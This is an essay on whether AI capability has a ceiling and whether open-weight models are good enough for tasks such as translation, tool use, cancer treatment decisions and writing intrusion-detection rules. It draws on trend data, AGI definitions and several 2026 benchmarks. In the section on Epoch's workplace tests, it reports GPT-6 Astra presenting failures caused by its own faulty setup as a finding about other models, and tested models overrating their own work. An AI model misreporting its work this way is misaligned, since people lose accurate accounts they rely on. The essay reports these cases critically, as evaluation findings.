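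The test's maximum score can't explain those similar scores, so they are better evidence of a plateau than scores near 100% would be. But companies that train similar networks on similar data could get similar results even if all their models were improving quickly. Giving the same test to several generations of models would show whether they are still improving.

### Why a trend cannot reveal a distant ceiling

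Even a perfect measure of capability might give no warning of a ceiling. Ord explains that exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which rises faster and faster at first and then levels off. The simplest S-curve follows the equation

growth rate of A = kA × (1 − A/K)

Here A is capability, K is the ceiling and k sets the initial growth rate. While A is a tiny fraction of K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As A approaches K, the term shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop.

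Suppose two technologies both start at 1 and at first double every year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 1,000,000. After t years, a technology with ceiling K has reached K ÷ (1 + (K − 1) ÷ 2ᵗ).

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| 8 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 970 | about 31,700 |
| 20 | 999 | about 512,000 |

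After five years the two technologies differ by only 3%, although one ceiling is a thousand times as high as the other. Ordinary measurement error could easily hide the difference. By year 10 the technology with the higher ceiling is about twice as advanced as the other, and by year 20 it is about 500 times as advanced.

The equation also implies that a slowdown is hard to detect early. A technology that has reached 3% of its ceiling has a growth rate only 3% lower than at the start, and one that has reached half its ceiling is growing half as fast. An observer can detect the slowdown only if the error in the measured growth rate is smaller than the drop.

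METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days, with an uncertainty range of 162 to 223 days. At the slow end of that range, growth would be 12% below the central estimate. On a simple S-curve, growth has slowed by 12% when a technology reaches 12% of its ceiling. The ceiling is then about three doublings away, or a little over a year and a half at the original pace. A method could therefore be quite near its limit while its trend still looked exponential.

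Real progress might not follow such a smooth curve. It could stop abruptly if funding ran out, and a slowdown could end if someone found a better method, as happened when transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

Accelerating progress would not rule out a ceiling either. Ord says growth faster than exponential can also be the first part of an S-curve. Such growth would probably end sooner than exponential growth, though not necessarily at a lower level. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows when such a slowdown would begin if AI automated AI research.

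### The pace of progress in late 2026

Trends can show whether progress has already plateaued, and recent ones show no sign of it. Epoch AI scales its capability index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Mantell and Stewart report that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026, behind two other models. The best score rose by 20 points in about 14 months, then by more than 16 in the next 14. A point may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, but a plateau should have produced a much smaller rise.

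METR's time horizons have grown quickly too. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the plot that METR replaced in November, compared with 196 days in METR's original analysis, which covered a longer period. How a model compares with the trend can depend on the success rate used. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was slightly above the trend for tasks that a model completes half the time, but on the trend or slightly below it for tasks completed 80% of the time.

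A single release can also make a trend look very different. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares Opus 4.6 with Claude Mythos Preview, which followed two months later. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the newer model scored about 8 points higher, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Anthropic's estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times the earlier one.

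In November, METR published a broader study of whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its conclusions. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

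This is the most direct evidence against a nearby ceiling, because METR could examine confidential information from inside a leading company. But outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

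By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI had automated some parts of the work. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more enthusiastic the following month. In an interview that Faisal reports on, he called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had launched four of them between October 13 and November 18, but they offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so their number is weak evidence of how fast the best model was improving. Kavukcuoglu also had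 products to promote, and he did not claim that the process could run without people.

The report and the interview may both be accurate. Economists who study research have long noted that ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances, which Ord calls the fishing-out effect. If AI does more of the research while each new idea takes more work, capability can rise at a steady rate even though AI's help is essential. Google's steady index is therefore compatible with both valuable help from AI and diminishing returns.

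Projecting the faster estimates far into the future would be risky. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of explosive self-improvement rest on growth assumptions that have too little support. Part of the recent acceleration may also be temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so developers could increase its compute much faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a large share, its compute can grow only as fast as the total. Progress might then slow for a while even if the methods were still far from their limit.

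## Human-level and science-fiction-level intelligence as standards

Recent trends show no plateau, so systems at or above human level remain a real possibility. But people who judge today's open models against such systems seldom define those systems, and how weak the models look depends heavily on the definition.

### AGI and superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues define human-level AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Today's models already outperform people in many respects, so the first AGI would be superhuman at many tasks. It would differ from present systems mainly by having fewer weaknesses.

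Superintelligence is a much higher standard. A superintelligence would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field, on virtually any problem. The experts would have ten years to work on the problem, and the superintelligence would have perhaps one. Even with only 10,000 experts, it would have to do the equivalent of 100,000 person-years of work in that year.

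The experts in this thought experiment can use only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Otherwise they could in theory build a superintelligence first and have it solve the problem, and no machine would ever count as better than people. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent once help from a large group of people makes virtually no difference to it. They rejected this definition, partly because it makes people sound obsolete, even though someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

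The two standards are far apart. A system as good as a human expert in every field would be well beyond AGI and still far short of superintelligence. Morris and colleagues (2024), whose scheme Genewein and colleagues draw on, divide the range between the standards more finely by comparing AI with adults who have the relevant skill.

| Level in Morris and colleagues' scheme | Performance of a general system on most cognitive tasks | Nearest standard in Genewein and colleagues |
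|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | None |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Human-level AGI |
| Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults | Between AGI and superintelligence |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults | Between AGI and superintelligence |
| Superhuman | Better than every individual | Superintelligence, which must also beat large groups of experts |

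Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the Competent level, but the median person and the median skilled adult can differ greatly in ability. Most people can't interpret a chest X-ray, while radiologists do it every day. An open model could easily outperform the median person at this task and still be much worse than the median radiologist.

The claim that human-level AGI would make today's models look inadequate depends on whose ability counts as human level. A machine that knew only as much law as the median person would probably draft worse contracts than today's open models do. The claim is plausible only if "human level" means the level of professionals in each field.

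Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a definition closer to that, under which AGI would be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do with a computer. This leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most jobs, since using a computer is only one of their many tasks. Even by this definition, Mollick considers Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI, because it falls well behind people at important parts of many tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that "Greg", presumably the company's president Greg Brockman, had declared that AGI was here. People can disagree about whether AGI has arrived solely because they define it differently.

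### Machine minds in fiction

"Science-fiction-level intelligence" is even vaguer, because machine minds in fiction differ so much. Data, the android in *Star Trek*, is a complete artificial person. The Minds that run spaceships and societies in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are far more capable than any human institution. The computer in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* becomes practically omnipotent after discovering a quantum trick that lets it rearrange matter.

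Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks. An artificial person would also have to move around, get along with people, and keep learning from experience for years. Present models are weak at continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. Human brains show that physics permits a compact object with all these abilities. Most researchers assume a computer could reproduce these abilities, because they think a computer can simulate any physical process. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees and has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer can calculate.

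Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean, roughly, a mind far more capable than any institution. No known physical law rules it out, but nobody has shown how to build it. They allow that it could consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which would look more like a very fast, very well-run organisation than a single character in a novel.

Known limits rule out only an omnipotent mind. Nothing can send information faster than light, and the Bekenstein bound limits how much information a finite space with finite energy can hold. Making things takes time, energy and materials. Experiments on living bodies or economies have to run at the pace of the real world unless someone can simulate them precisely enough. Logic and mathematics also impose limits, such as the undecidability of the halting problem.

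These limits seldom settle practical questions, though. Genewein and colleagues point out that they don't show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state. Someone who says AI will never do one of these things needs an argument specific to that task.

### Two mistakes about upper limits

Arguments about superintelligence often go wrong because people treat it as omnipotence. In the August 2026 essay on "AI pills", Mowshowitz describes a common version in which people assume that a superintelligence would have to know everything or be able to do anything, correctly reject that as impossible, and conclude that superintelligence is impossible too.

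Mowshowitz recounts a dispute in which a commentator called Adi accused the AI safety community of switching between using "superintelligence" to mean a being that is omnipotent by definition and using it to mean the hypothetical end state of current AI research. Someone who makes this switch can defend the modest claim while drawing conclusions from the extravagant one. Mowshowitz agreed that this happens but thought that people more often treat superintelligence as an ordinary technology because it would have limits, which Adi considered equally wrong. People who make this second mistake overlook the range between human ability and the physical limits, as do those who confuse having an upper bound with being near it.

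Because nobody knows where those limits lie, Mowshowitz avoids relying on exotic inventions such as self-replicating nanomachines, despite thinking them fairly likely. A critic can dismiss the whole argument by attacking its most speculative claim. A system that combined all the mental abilities people already have, and ran them much faster and in parallel, would outperform any person without needing any new ability. This is a better argument than one from nanotechnology, but it still assumes that somebody can build such a system.

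### Whether progress would naturally stop at human level

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) gives biological reasons to doubt that human level is a natural limit. The width of the birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head, and brains need a great deal of energy. Signals travel slowly along neurons, and wiring takes up a larger share of the volume in larger brains. These constraints are unrelated to how much a more intelligent mind could achieve, so it would be a coincidence if greater intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level where they stopped evolution from increasing it.

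A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, which suggests that small changes can matter a lot. People did not need exponentially more brain tissue to get so far ahead. But the comparison covers only one step, so it doesn't show that another fourfold increase would have a similar effect.

Sotala then asks how a machine could surpass human experts, and breaks expertise into pattern recognition and mental simulation. Pattern recognition lets an expert see which features of a situation matter, as when a firefighter recognises a typical garage fire. Mental simulation lets the expert work through what might happen next, such as whether a rescue harness would injure someone.

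People can simulate very little at a time. According to research that Sotala cites, a typical mental simulation contains about three causes and six steps. One professor forecast fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism using only inflation, unemployment and the foreign exchange rate. Less skilled experts named only two quantities and ran no simulation. The professor overestimated how fast unemployment would rise, because the government closed unproductive plants more slowly than it had said it would. A larger model could have included the government's caution as another variable.

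Sotala infers that a machine with a larger working memory could predict much better, perhaps without considering vastly more factors. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, the best forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, though they probably did not consider many times as much information.

Ten years later, the evidence for this is mixed. Language models can take in several books in seconds, far more than any person can keep in mind. Yet in the summer of 2026 the best AI forecasters had only matched professionals, so extra memory has evidently not been enough to produce clearly superhuman forecasts. Sotala had anticipated one possible reason: human working memory may depend on the ability to tell relevant information from irrelevant information, which extra computer memory does not provide.

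The case for pattern recognition has held up better. In 2016 Sotala could already cite AlphaGo, which had beaten one of the world's best Go players with moves that professionals considered creative. Statistical programs could also judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends could. People had not noticed these patterns, although the data was available.

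Sotala also considers whether greater intelligence stops being useful at the top of the human range. A study that followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young Americans for decades found large differences even among the most able 1%.

| Group | Earned a doctorate | Gained tenure at a top-50 US university | Earned a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 1% | – | 1% |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
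| Top quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 0.01% | – | – | 19% |

These figures fit the idea that more intelligence keeps helping, but they don't establish it. Universities award a limited number of tenured posts, so a slightly more able candidate can win one without being much more useful. Patents are less competitive, so the sharp rise in the last column is better evidence. But the study covers only the human range, and returns could diminish anywhere above it.

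Machines have other advantages that don't depend on deeper thought. The owner of a trained system can make thousands of copies, have them learn from different experiences, and then combine what they learned. Human experts have to compress their knowledge into words, and their students have to reconstruct it. Genewein and colleagues expect such advantages to grow as computers improve.

Running more copies of a system will not necessarily improve its judgement. A thousand copies may all misread a contract in the same way. Genewein and colleagues accept that running more copies would not make any one of them more intelligent, although a well-organised group might still be far more capable than its members. They also mention machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that human limitations can be useful. People take in and give out information slowly, so they have to form compact ideas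 about the world and each other. Machines that can exchange data in bulk may never need such ideas, and so may never develop them.

None of this shows how far above human level machines could get, and that distance determines how bad today's models would look by comparison.

### The case for little useful room above people

Some people accept that machines may become more intelligent than people but doubt that it would make much difference, partly because the world is hard to predict. Lawrence argued in 2016 that uncertainty accumulates as one looks further ahead, as it does in chaotic systems such as the weather, until more computing power no longer helps. If good decisions depend on good predictions, this would limit the value of intelligence.

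Sotala cites a 1992 comparison of human experts in which chess masters, accountants and weather forecasters performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts did not. The successful professions tend to get quick, clear feedback on similar cases. An intelligence analyst may never find out whether a judgement was right, and so can't learn much from it. A machine would have the same problem wherever feedback is scarce.

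But how predictable a field is depends partly on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories. A system also doesn't need to foresee everything, just as a person can steer a canoe down rapids without predicting every current. Sotala makes the same point with chess. Nobody can plan a whole game from the first move, but a stronger player responds better to each new position and usually wins.

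Mowshowitz describes other sceptics who think there is little left to discover, since a steak can get only so tender and a life only so long. Mowshowitz concedes that they may have a point about the most intense pleasures a human brain can feel, but strongly disagrees about health and lifespan. That disagreement is easier to assess than one about intelligence in general. Many diseases remain incurable, so medicine clearly has room to improve.

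Mowshowitz considers it reasonable, though mistaken, to expect AI to transform the economy and then level off below superintelligence. Mowshowitz would find that view more credible if returns clearly diminished for a sustained period, especially if people using last year's model no longer felt far behind. Like Carlini, Mowshowitz asks sceptics to commit themselves, by naming the least impressive thing they think AI will never do.

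### Failing at a job and looking poor by comparison

The third premise of the argument against open models was that they would look inadequate beside a human-level or superhuman system. But a model can be inadequate only for a particular task, and current models range from superhuman to incompetent depending on the task.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system handles unfamiliar puzzles. Very few people could approach the mathematics score. Epoch AI then gave the same model a more ordinary research task, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding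 about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them.

Epoch graded this and its other workplace tasks as it would grade an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to AI. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. If a person had submitted the results, Epoch would have rejected every one or sent it back for revision.

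*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% to 82% in less than a month. The two models lead Epoch's capability index with roughly equal scores, so the index did not predict which would do better at real work. Indices that put the best open models three months behind may also fail to predict how those models compare at real work.

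In research tasks, the models typically reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. In the October round, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from, but its chart was too crowded to communicate its point. The models also rated their own work above better work by people, which is a reason to distrust AI reviewers, including the one that praised open models in the developer's trial of July 2026. The models also had successes, such as in November, when two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

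Mollick found similar weaknesses in taste. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched all 35 major works on the syllabus and built a website that Mollick thinks would have taken people months. He found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the next was a childish game that involved ringing bells. Fable corrected each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but never found one by itself.

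Paid freelance work provides a broader test. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which covers projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges count a project as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, the best AI agent in an earlier test succeeded at 2.5% of 240 projects. The newest models do substantially better.

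All these tests use human performance as the standard, so they can show that models are inadequate without comparing them to a superintelligence. Since the best closed models can't yet replace Epoch's researchers, open models that trail them probably can't either. That would remain true even if AI had already reached its maximum capability.

An acceptable chart will still be acceptable even if it looks poor beside a more elegant one that a later model may draw. Hong and colleagues dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. Buyers already distinguish between acceptable and better work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark that many tasks can't justify the price of Fable 5.2, let alone a more powerful successor. Their benchmark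 leaves out industries such as real estate and government to concentrate on work where they expect the best models to matter most.

There is also work that nobody can do yet, such as curing most forms of dementia. Today's open models are inadequate for that, but so are closed models and medical researchers. Every human expert would also look inadequate compared with a superintelligence, but hospitals don't judge their doctors by that standard, because patients need treatment now and no superintelligence exists. The possibility of superintelligence is likewise no reason to reject an open model that does its job.

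Premise 3 is therefore false of tasks such as making basic charts, but true of much of research, design and medicine, where a better system would show how much today's models leave undone.

### When such systems might arrive

If systems far more capable than today's were due within a year, even a buyer with modest needs might wait for them. Forecasts of when such systems will arrive differ by decades, largely because they refer to different milestones.

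In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This standard is close to the Expert level of Morris and colleagues, but AI must meet it in every such occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both groups answered in April and May 2026, before that autumn's results in mathematics and computer science.

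Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) asked about a much narrower milestone. Of the Anthropic staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Both groups answered in August and largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve. The staff may know more about forthcoming models, but they work for a company that depends on rapid progress.

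The two forecasts don't contradict each other. A system could make a prize-winning discovery in chemistry decades before it was a better teacher, manager and lawyer than nine in ten professionals. The discovery requires great strength in only one area, so it can come while the system still has weaknesses that keep it from mastering every occupation. Genewein and colleagues think AGI may come within a decade or less, which is earlier than the institute's dates, but their standard, the median person, is also much easier to meet than the best tenth of a profession.

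Neither survey gives a date for superintelligence. A forecast of when AI will be able to do a particular job is more useful to someone choosing a model. Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own work in February 2026. AI failed every task, but Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

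## What makes an open model good enough

An open model can be good enough by three standards. By an absolute standard, it only has to do a given task to a fixed level of quality. By a relative standard, it has to be close to the best model available. By a competitive standard, it has to compete with the models that rivals or attackers use. People who argue about open models often apply different standards without noticing. Not knowing the maximum capability of AI affects each standard differently.

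### One model, three verdicts

Suppose a company downloads an open model and never updates it. The company uses the model to translate letters from foreign suppliers, help its engineers with their research, and monitor its network for intruders.

An absolute standard suits the letters because the quality they need doesn't depend on how well other models translate. Each translation has to be accurate and readable, but a contract needs more care than a note about a late delivery. The required quality also depends on who checks the result, since a bilingual employee can catch the occasional mistake.

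The engineers want the best research assistant they can get, because it might suggest an experiment that a weaker one would miss. They will accept a slightly weaker model, but not a much weaker one. For network security, how good the company's model has to be depends on the attackers, whose own model may find holes that the company's missed.

The table follows the company's model through two changes in the outside world. The scores are invented.

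| | Today | A better closed model appears | Attackers get an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's open model | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Best model available | 75 | 95 | 95 |
| Attackers' best model | 65 | 65 | 95 |
| Letters (needs a score of 60) | Good enough | Good enough | Good enough |
| Research (needs to be within 10 points of the best) | Good enough | Not good enough | Not good enough |
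| Network (needs to match the attackers) | Good enough | Good enough | Not good enough |

The open model stops being good enough for the research assistant as soon as the new closed model appears, but it remains good enough for the network until attackers have something as good as the closed model. The company may not find out when that happens, so it has reason to prepare as soon as such a model exists.

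The ceiling doesn't affect whether the model is good enough for the letters. For the other two jobs, it affects only what can be promised about the future. If no system could ever score above 80, the open model would always be within ten points of the best, and the engineers could stop watching the market. If the ceiling is far higher, or nobody knows where it is, the model may be close enough today, but nobody can promise that it always will be. Even a ceiling of 80 would not make the network safe, because attackers could reach 80 while the company's model stayed at 70.

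### The case of the 747

Even if far more capable models are possible, people may decide that they aren't worth the money. Raffel argues this with a story about aircraft from a talk on web design by Maciej Cegłowski. When Boeing developed the 747 in the mid-1960s, aircraft had been getting faster and larger for years, and some people thought that commercial space travel would soon follow. Boeing treated the 747 as secondary to its planned supersonic airliner. Sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747. Halving the length of a transatlantic flight was not worth the noise of supersonic aircraft or the cost of building and flying them.

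The OECD used aircraft as its parallel for a stall in AI progress. Raffel argues that airliners settled at a speed well below what was technically possible, so a high limit on AI capability does not guarantee that anyone will pay to approach it.

Language models could follow the same course because scaling them up is expensive. Raffel cites an estimate by Epoch AI that training costs rise about fivefold a year, and leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion. At that rate, OpenAI's costs would rise 125-fold in three years, to about $1.25 trillion, more than the whole industry now spends each year on AI hardware and data centres.

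Raffel doubts the benefits will keep up. Where models already help a lot, he finds it hard to imagine what a better one would add, and he asks whether a model needs to settle famous mathematical conjectures to supply a taco recipe. He also recounts how the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable to fix a simple user interface bug. Fable built its own framework for running the application and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better, and that the extra capability mostly let the user be lazy.

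He would prefer developers to shrink the models that are already good enough. He cites another Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which would reduce it to an eighth in two years.

The comparison with aircraft works well for a fixed task. A seven-hour flight takes three and a half hours at twice the speed. Doubling the speed again saves only another hour and three quarters, and no aircraft can save more than seven hours. Similarly, a better model can only slightly improve a translation that has one small slip per page.

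But speed serves a single purpose, while more capable models can handle new tasks, which people tend to discover only once a model can do them. People's needs may therefore keep growing, though the new tasks may not be valuable enough to cover the rising costs.

The costs also work differently. A supersonic airliner burns more fuel on every flight, so every passenger has to pay for the speed. A developer trains a model once and can spread that cost over all its users, although larger models usually cost more to run as well. Raffel may be too dismissive of laziness, since people buy automation largely to avoid work. Fable spared its user the work of setting up the right tools, and whether that is worth the price depends on how much the user's time is worth.

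Airlines could settle for the 747's speed partly because a passenger loses nothing when someone else arrives sooner. Air forces kept buying supersonic aircraft because their pilots might have to fight an enemy who had them. Raffel's argument is persuasive for tasks with an absolute standard, but it hardly applies to work where success depends on how well a rival does.

### Simple tool use

Raffel suspects that a "big enough" model is considerably smaller than current frontier models. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested this for agents. An agent may call a model many times to fulfil one request, and most of the calls are routine, such as looking up a record or submitting a form. Companies often send all of these calls to an expensive frontier model.

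Karmakar and Chatterjee compared GPT-5 with 16 open models of 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, which they ran on a Mac. They wrote 30 tasks, five in each of six tiers of increasing difficulty. Every task used the same eight tools, which did things like searching records and checking constraints in a small database. A run passed only if the model gave the right answer and took the required steps. There were 16,542 runs in total. The table shows the pass rates of GPT-5 and of the best open model overall, Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters.

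| What the tier demands | Gemma 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80% |
| Using one tool | 100% | 98% |
| Using two tools in sequence | 73% | 82% |
| Choosing the next step from an earlier result | 53% | 51% |
| Combining several sources that may conflict | 40% | 42% |
| Planning many steps under lasting constraints | 0% | 10% |
| **Overall** | **60.0%** | **59.6%** |

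Even a model of 3 or 4 billion parameters passes at least 80% of the time on the two easiest tiers. A company whose agents mostly do such work can use a small open model. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculate that Gemma running on a Mac costs about a fifteenth as much per completed task as GPT-5.

None of the small open models reached 60% on any of the three hardest tiers, and neither did GPT-5, the closed model a company might have bought instead. All of them therefore fail an absolute standard for that work.

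The equal overall scores are misleading. All of GPT-5's failures on the easiest tier came from one task, in which it summarised an incident in technical vocabulary that the scoring program did not recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee blame the model, because Gemma passed the same task every time. If GPT-5 had passed it too, its overall score would have been about 63%. The overall score also counts simple instructions as much as planning, so it is no use to a company that needs long plans.

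Some failures on the hard tiers had simple causes. Ministral 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, worked through one purchasing task correctly but never submitted its answer. Adding an instruction that it must submit raised its score from no passes in five attempts to five out of five. The same instruction did not help four other models, including GPT-5. GPT-5 did better on that task with twice as many steps, passing four times in nine instead of once. So a model that seems inadequate may only need different scaffolding, but no single change helped every model.

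Each tier had only five tasks, so these results are a rough guide. They are also out of date as a comparison with the frontier, because GPT-5 is more than a year old and the largest open models are now far bigger than the ones tested. They are still useful evidence that simple tool use requires little capability, since newer and larger models only add to the options.

### Close to the leader but still inadequate

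Medicine is the opposite case, where open models do well by a relative standard but badly by an absolute one. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four closed and five open models on 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. Of these, 1,586 came from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres, and the other 419 from published reports on patients with colorectal cancer. A program with fixed rules graded the answers, and two oncologists who reviewed a sample agreed with 93% of its verdicts.

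On the guideline questions, the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 37.2% correct. GLM-5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was second with 32.5%. Three more open models scored slightly above the closed GPT-5.5 (30.2%), but the differences between those five models were not statistically significant. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also closed, came last with 15.8%.

GLM-5.1 thus achieved about seven eighths of the leader's score, but it gave wrong or incomplete answers to two thirds of the questions. A hospital that considered only how far open models were behind the leader would find this encouraging, even though a model that matched the leader could still be unfit to make treatment decisions.

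All nine models failed on the same 42.1% of the decisions, including 66.4% of those from case reports. In the case reports, the reference answer was the treatment the patient's doctors had chosen. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so a model could disagree with them and still give sound standard advice. The guideline questions are better evidence, and no model could answer 35.7% of those. Wrong reference answers can't explain much of these failures. Two other oncologists checked 80 of the decisions that every model got wrong, and both judged the reference answer wrong in only two.

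The models did best when they had to choose between treatments within one section of a guideline, and much worse when they first had to work out which section applied. For example, if a woman with breast cancer develops tumours in the brain, her care has to follow a different section. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 got 13% to 14% of such questions right, while no open model got more than 2.2%. The open models' good overall scores therefore didn't show how far behind they were on this kind of decision, although 14% is also too low to rely on.

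Open models were more cautious than some closed ones. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview committed to an answer unsafely or too early on about 21% of the guideline questions, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models. A hospital most concerned about rash decisions might well prefer an open model to GPT-5.5, even though their scores are similar.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that more training data will not fix the shared weakness, and that new kinds of model will be needed. Their evidence for that is thin. They tested models released between June 2025 and April 2026, before Claude Fable, GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and a failure that nine models share may still disappear in the next generation.

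They also propose giving AI a smaller job, with systems that detect when a model can't handle a case and pass the decision to a doctor. An open model might be good enough for that job before it is good enough for all of cancer care. But the models were also poor at identifying when they lacked information. The best got only 24% of the questions that tested this right, so a hospital would need some other way to decide when a doctor should take over.

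### Writing detection rules

In some demanding work, open models have caught up with closed ones. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) compared 19 open and 7 closed models on writing detection rules, which organisations run over their computer logs to spot intruders. To write a rule, a specialist reads a report on a new attack, works out which logs would have recorded it, searches them for evidence, and describes the pattern that should raise an alarm. The benchmark, CTI-REALM, has 50 such tasks. Models score between 0 and 1, with the finished rule counting for 65% of the score.

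The benchmark normally limits a model to 70 messages per task. A model that reaches the limit scores zero on the whole task, even for steps it has completed. One open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ran out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks. With a higher limit it finished them all, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62. At the standard limit, the scores of the best open model and the best closed model were too close to show which was better. The table gives some of the results with a limit of 300 messages, which no model reached.

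| Model | Type | Score | Cost of all 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | Open | 0.74 | $2 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 0.72 | $32 |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 0.71 | $28 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 0.70 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.69 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.68 | at least $9 |

Garg and colleagues claim only that the best open models matched the closed ones. In another run GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70, which would have put it third, so the order of the top models is partly due to chance. The difference in cost is far too large to be chance, and GLM-5.3-flash is cheap enough that its users can afford the extra messages it needs.

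The benchmark's scoring is lenient in places. It grades the results that a model reports but never runs the detection search that the model submits. Garg and colleagues therefore ran the submitted searches on 36 of the tasks and compared the results with reference answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best closed model scored 0.78 and the best open model 0.75. The gap between the medians was wider, at 0.71 for closed models and 0.57 for open ones, but the open group included several very small models.

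Even the leading models made many mistakes. On average, GLM-5.3-flash's searches found 85% of the events in the reference answers, and about a third of the events they returned were not in those answers. A security team could use such a model to draft rules but would still have to check them.

This comparison also left out Claude Fable, GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so it shows parity with strong closed models but not with the best. It used records of past attacks, but a real intruder can read about the new rule and change tactics. The defenders' model then has to be good enough to counter whatever the intruder's model generates next.

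### When attackers can find the same flaws

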